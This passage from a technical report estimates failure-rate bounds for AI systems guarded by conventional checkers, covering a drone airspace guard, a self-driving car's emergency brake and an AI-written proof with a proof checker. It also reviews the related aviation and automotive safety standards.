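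The standard requires conventional assurance for the safety monitor, the recovery function, the switch between the AI system and the recovery function, and the component that checks incoming data, but not for the AI system. How strict that assurance must be depends on a separate safety assessment, so compliance does not imply any particular failure rate. ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active. It wrote the standard for unmanned aircraft but expects that parts of it may also suit crewed aircraft.

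ASTM also wants makers to be able to upgrade the untrusted function after certification without repeating most of the approval. The numbers partly support this. If a new version of the AI system tried to leave the airspace ten times as often, the bound would rise only from 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.0 × 10⁻⁶, because the shared receiver's contribution would not change. But the new version could fail in ways that are harder to correct, for example by approaching the boundary faster. If that also raised u to 5%, the bound would be 5.2 × 10⁻⁵.

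The wording of the claim matters even more than the inputs. If people are walking underneath, the drone can hurt someone without leaving its airspace. Suppose that FA covers all dangerous failures and that a tenth of them happen inside the permitted airspace. The bound is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about nine times higher. Keeping people out of the area below would lower it substantially, but neither a second receiver nor a perfect checker would lower it much.

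### A published failure rate for a learned component

A checker that must recognise objects usually relies on machine learning, so assessors need another way to put a figure on its failure rate. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through an example for NASA. While an aircraft taxis, a neural network looks for "No Entry" signs in images from an onboard camera. If it finds one, the system warns the crew.

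The pilots are responsible for seeing the signs, so the crew is the primary system and the learned system is the checker. For this reason, an earlier safety assessment classed a failure of the warning as minor, which allows up to 10⁻³ failures per flight hour. It then allocated 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Since an aircraft encounters two such signs per flight on average, Pai uses half that rate, 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, as the target for the learned component.

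The network gets 12 images of each sign, and the system issues a warning if it finds the sign in at least six. The warning therefore fails only if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If it misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this is

P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This equals the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, where the chance of failure is 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses one image in ten can thus, on paper, support a system that misses only one sign in 20,000.

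A developer needs about 26,400 independent samples to check the network's error rate to within 0.012, which is half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. That number is practical, and testing the whole system against a very low failure rate would take far more samples.

The weak point is the assumption that the 12 images are independent, since they all show the same sign through the same camera within a few seconds. Suppose that 1% of signs are hard to see because of fog or glare, and that the network misses 90% of the images of those signs and about 9.2% of all others. Its average miss rate is still 10%, so it passes the requirement. But the system will almost always miss the hard signs, so its failure rate is about 10⁻², or 50 times the target. This is the same problem of hard demands that arose with two channels. A test that counted missed signs instead of missed images would reveal the problem.

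### Case 2: a self-driving car with a learned emergency brake

A machine-learning system drives a car, and a separate emergency brake uses its own neural network to detect obstacles. Because the brake relies on machine learning, the calculation replaces PB with m, the share of preventable accidents in which the brake fails to act.

For FA, suppose that without the brake the car would be as safe as American drivers in 2013. They had about 3 × 10⁻⁷ fatal accidents per hour at an average of 30 mph. Suppose also that a sixth of these accidents come from scenes that both neural networks misread. Those accidents belong in M, which leaves 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ for FA. The bound is then 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ fatal accidents per hour.

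| Input | Value | Basis | Bound if this input is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FA: other fatal accidents without the brake | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour | Illustrative, scaled from human drivers | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| m: preventable accidents in which the brake does not act | 24% | Measured in simulation, for a different brake | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| u: accidents that braking cannot prevent | 50% | Illustrative | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
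| M: fatal accidents from scenes both networks misread | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour | Illustrative | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |

The brake lowers the rate by only about a third, so nearly all the safety has to come from the driving system. The accidents that braking cannot prevent contribute 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, more than everything else combined. If the brake were a thousand times better and missed only 2 × 10⁻⁴ of preventable accidents, the figure that Pai allocates to missed signs, the bound would fall by about 15%, to 1.75 × 10⁻⁷.

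The bound would be higher if the brake shared the driving system's perception of the road. If errors in that perception caused half of the fatal accidents, M and FA would both be 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the bound would rise to 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

Bloomfield and Rushby start with a target for driverless cars of one death per billion miles, about a tenth of the human rate. At 30 mph that is 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which the example misses by a factor of about seven. They doubt that even this target would satisfy the public. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, said that Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year and that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore find it plausible that the cars would have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. The target would then be between 3 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, as demanding as the one for airliners.

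Limiting where the car drives could do more than improving the brake. On a highway, a conventional radar brake can detect many dangers without machine learning, so assessors could claim that it is probably perfect for that task. Suppose that PB is 10⁻², that braking could prevent 90% of the fatal accidents there, and that shared parts add 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the car would otherwise have the same 3 × 10⁻⁷ fatal accidents per hour, the bound is 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That nearly meets the first target, but 90% is an optimistic assumption and the claim would apply only on the highway.

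A conventional brake also has a drawback that the formula leaves out. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, the driving system recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the brake detects only an unknown obstacle and stops the car hard. The driving system therefore has to account for the brake in its planning and may have to avoid safe manoeuvres that are likely to trigger it. A learned safety system between the driving system and the brake could help by changing lanes early.

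US regulators already consider automatic emergency braking worthwhile for human drivers. As Bloomfield and Rushby noted in June 2025, a federal rule, FMVSS 127, will require it on all new passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029. The rule does not establish how much less assurance a self-driving system needs because it has such a brake.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, uses monitors to test the safety argument itself, with extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim in that argument still holds. For example, the argument may depend on a car staying at least a metre away from pedestrians. If one car often gets closer, its sensors may be dirty or faulty, and if the whole fleet does, the design or the argument is probably wrong. Unlike fatal accidents, such near misses happen often enough to count. A developer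 could use them to detect that FA has changed after an update, but not to find its new value.

### Case 3: an AI-written proof and a small proof checker

An AI system writes a formal statement of a property that engineers care about, for example that a program always raises an alarm in certain situations. It then writes a proof, and the engineers rely on the result only if a small proof checker accepts it. A failure is an accepted result that is false in the sense the engineers meant. Failures are most naturally measured as a probability per result, so PA replaces FA. With the values below, the bound is 1.0 × 10⁻³ per result.

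| Input | Value | Basis | Bound if this input is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA: results that are wrong in some way before checking | 10% | Illustrative | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| PB: the proof checker is unsound | 10⁻⁵ | Rushby's judgement | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| u: wrong results that have a valid proof of the wrong statement | 1% | Illustrative | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| M: results recorded as accepted without a proper check | 10⁻⁶ per result | Illustrative | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

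Almost the whole bound comes from PA × u, the one result in 1,000 where the proof is flawless but the statement is not what the engineers meant. Halving PB, the doubt about the proof checker, lowers the bound by only 0.05%. An assessor alarmed by the faults found in Lean's kernel in July 2026 might raise PB a hundredfold, to 10⁻³, but the bound would rise by only about 10%.

Halving PA helps as much as halving u only if the AI system also writes half as many wrong statements. If it only gets better at proving things, it will produce fewer invalid proofs, but the checker would have rejected those anyway. If PA halves this way, u doubles and the bound stays the same. Better automated proof therefore saves a lot of work but doesn't make an accepted result more trustworthy.

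The rate of wrong statements is also the hardest input to measure. Experts would have to examine about 4,600 statements from the same process, and find every one correct, to show with 99% confidence that the rate is at most one in 1,000. The experts could make the same mistake as the AI system, especially if the requirement was ambiguous. Rushby's figure of 10⁻⁴ for errors in the formal statements would lower the bound to about 10⁻⁴, but he was writing about specifications that people had examined closely.

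Expert systems, popular in the 1980s, had a related weakness. They drew conclusions from human-written rules, which could be contradictory or incomplete as a set even if each rule was reasonable. Bloomfield and Rushby give this as one reason expert systems declined.

If the proof is about a checker, the result of this case can be used in another. Suppose an AI system had specified and verified the drone's guard. A bound of 10⁻³ on a false result would then support the PB of 10⁻³ in Case 1, provided the proof covered everything that could make the guard fail. If the AI system wrote a wrong statement for one guard in 100, PB would be about 10⁻² and the drone's bound would rise from 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. A fairly weak claim about the proof is enough for the drone because the guard matters only when the AI system flying the drone tries to leave the airspace.

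### How the three claims compare

Bloomfield and Rushby associate weak assurance with a failure rate of about 10⁻³, modest with about 10⁻⁶, strong with about 10⁻⁹ and exceptional with about 10⁻¹². They call these allocations speculative because the right value depends on how many systems are in use, how people use them and how much harm a failure does.

| Case | Without the checker | With the checker | Improvement | Largest contribution | Nearest level |
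|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 10⁻⁴ per hour | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour | About 80 times | Shared receiver | Modest |
| Self-driving car | 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour | 1.5 times | Accidents that braking cannot prevent | Modest |
| AI-written proof | 0.1 per result | 10⁻³ per result | 100 times | Wrong formal statements | Weak |

The car has the lowest failure rate, almost entirely because it is assumed to already drive as safely as a person. The proof checker reduces the failure rate the most, but the AI system it checks is wrong so often that the remaining rate is still the highest of the three.

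The same level can also mean very different amounts of harm. A thousand drones each flying 1,000 hours a year would together leave their airspace about once a year, and most of those exits might hurt nobody. A million cars each driven 300 hours a year would have about 60 fatal accidents a year, compared with 90 without the brake. An organisation that relied on 1,000 AI-written proofs a day would accept about one false result a day.

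With FA at 10⁻⁴, the drone could reach the strong level only if u and PB added up to less than 10⁻⁵, but Littlewood and Rushby consider values of PB between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible. With a better AI system, whose FA was 10⁻⁶, u and PB would only have to add up to less than 10⁻³. Showing this FA with 99% confidence would take about 4.6 million flight hours without an attempted exit, or roughly six months of continuous flight by 1,000 drones, which is expensive but possible. M would also have to be well below 10⁻⁹. No test could confirm that, so the claim would rest on an argument that the two systems share nothing important.

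None of the three cases comes near the exceptional level, which Bloomfield and Rushby suggest for existential risks. They criticise developers who speak of such risks but rely on weak methods such as testing and "red teams" (people who try to make a system misbehave). A checker does not close this gap, because with a target of 10⁻¹², even a one-in-a-billion chance of a shared fault that disabled both systems would be a thousand times too high.

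### What aviation rules allow

The aviation guideline ARP4754 allows a Level C primary system with a Level A monitor to meet Level A, the most critical level. Littlewood and Rushby wrote in 2012 that a revision was adding rules for calculating other acceptable combinations.

SAE has since revised the guideline, and the current version is *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023). The FAA, the American regulator, recognises the guideline through a circular, *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), which is still active. Jama Software, which sells engineering software, reports in *ARP4754B Explained* that the earlier revision, ARP4754A, remains the recognised baseline and that most active civil programmes still follow it.

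Bloomfield and Rushby associate Level C software with roughly 10⁻⁶, and Level A functions must meet 10⁻⁹. The rule assumes that the monitor covers every dangerous failure and shares nothing with the function it monitors. Under the formula, a monitor with a PB of 10⁻³ closes the gap only if both assumptions hold. If 1% of the dangerous failures were out of scope (u = 0.01), the bound would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, eleven times too high. Assessors may be able to rule this out for a conventional function with a short list of hazards, but for a learned function they are less likely to know u than any other number in the formula.

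These figures are also only a rough translation. Pai explains that aviation guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software. The levels determine how rigorous the development must be, so a developer can satisfy Level C without showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁶.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have shown that learned functions can reach Level C in selected applications, including runway sign recognition, but describes the standard methods as insufficient above that level. A Level C learned function with a conventional Level A monitor would nominally fit the old rule, though regulators have not yet settled their rules for machine learning.

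Europe's rules for AI in aviation are still proposals. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had put its first proposed AI rules out for comment and planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. EASA says the first proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the EU's AI Act. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still presented its approach as that proposal and a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI. The industry's standard for developing learned components, a joint project of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, was also unfinished in November 2026, according to *GURU* (2026).

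Under EASA's draft guidance, test results are not enough, because no finite set of tests can show that a model is right for every possible input. Christensen and colleagues study a design that avoids this problem for a system that warns pilots of collisions. A table already lists the correct advice for every situation, but even a heavily reduced version takes up more than two gigabytes, and a current flight computer may have only 512 megabytes of memory. The researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce simplified versions of the table.

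They then compared each network's output with every entry and stored the network's mistakes in a small correction table. In the best designs, the network was right for at least 97% of the entries. The computer checks the correction table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. The combination gives the original table's answer for every entry, and for horizontal manoeuvres it takes up almost a thousand times less space than the original table.

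For situations that match a table entry, the design has no out-of-scope failures relative to the table, and assessors do not need to estimate how often the network is wrong. This guarantee does not cover situations between two entries, and any wrong advice in the original table remains. The guarantee also requires a complete list of right answers, which the drone's AI system, the self-driving car and the author of a new formal statement all lack.
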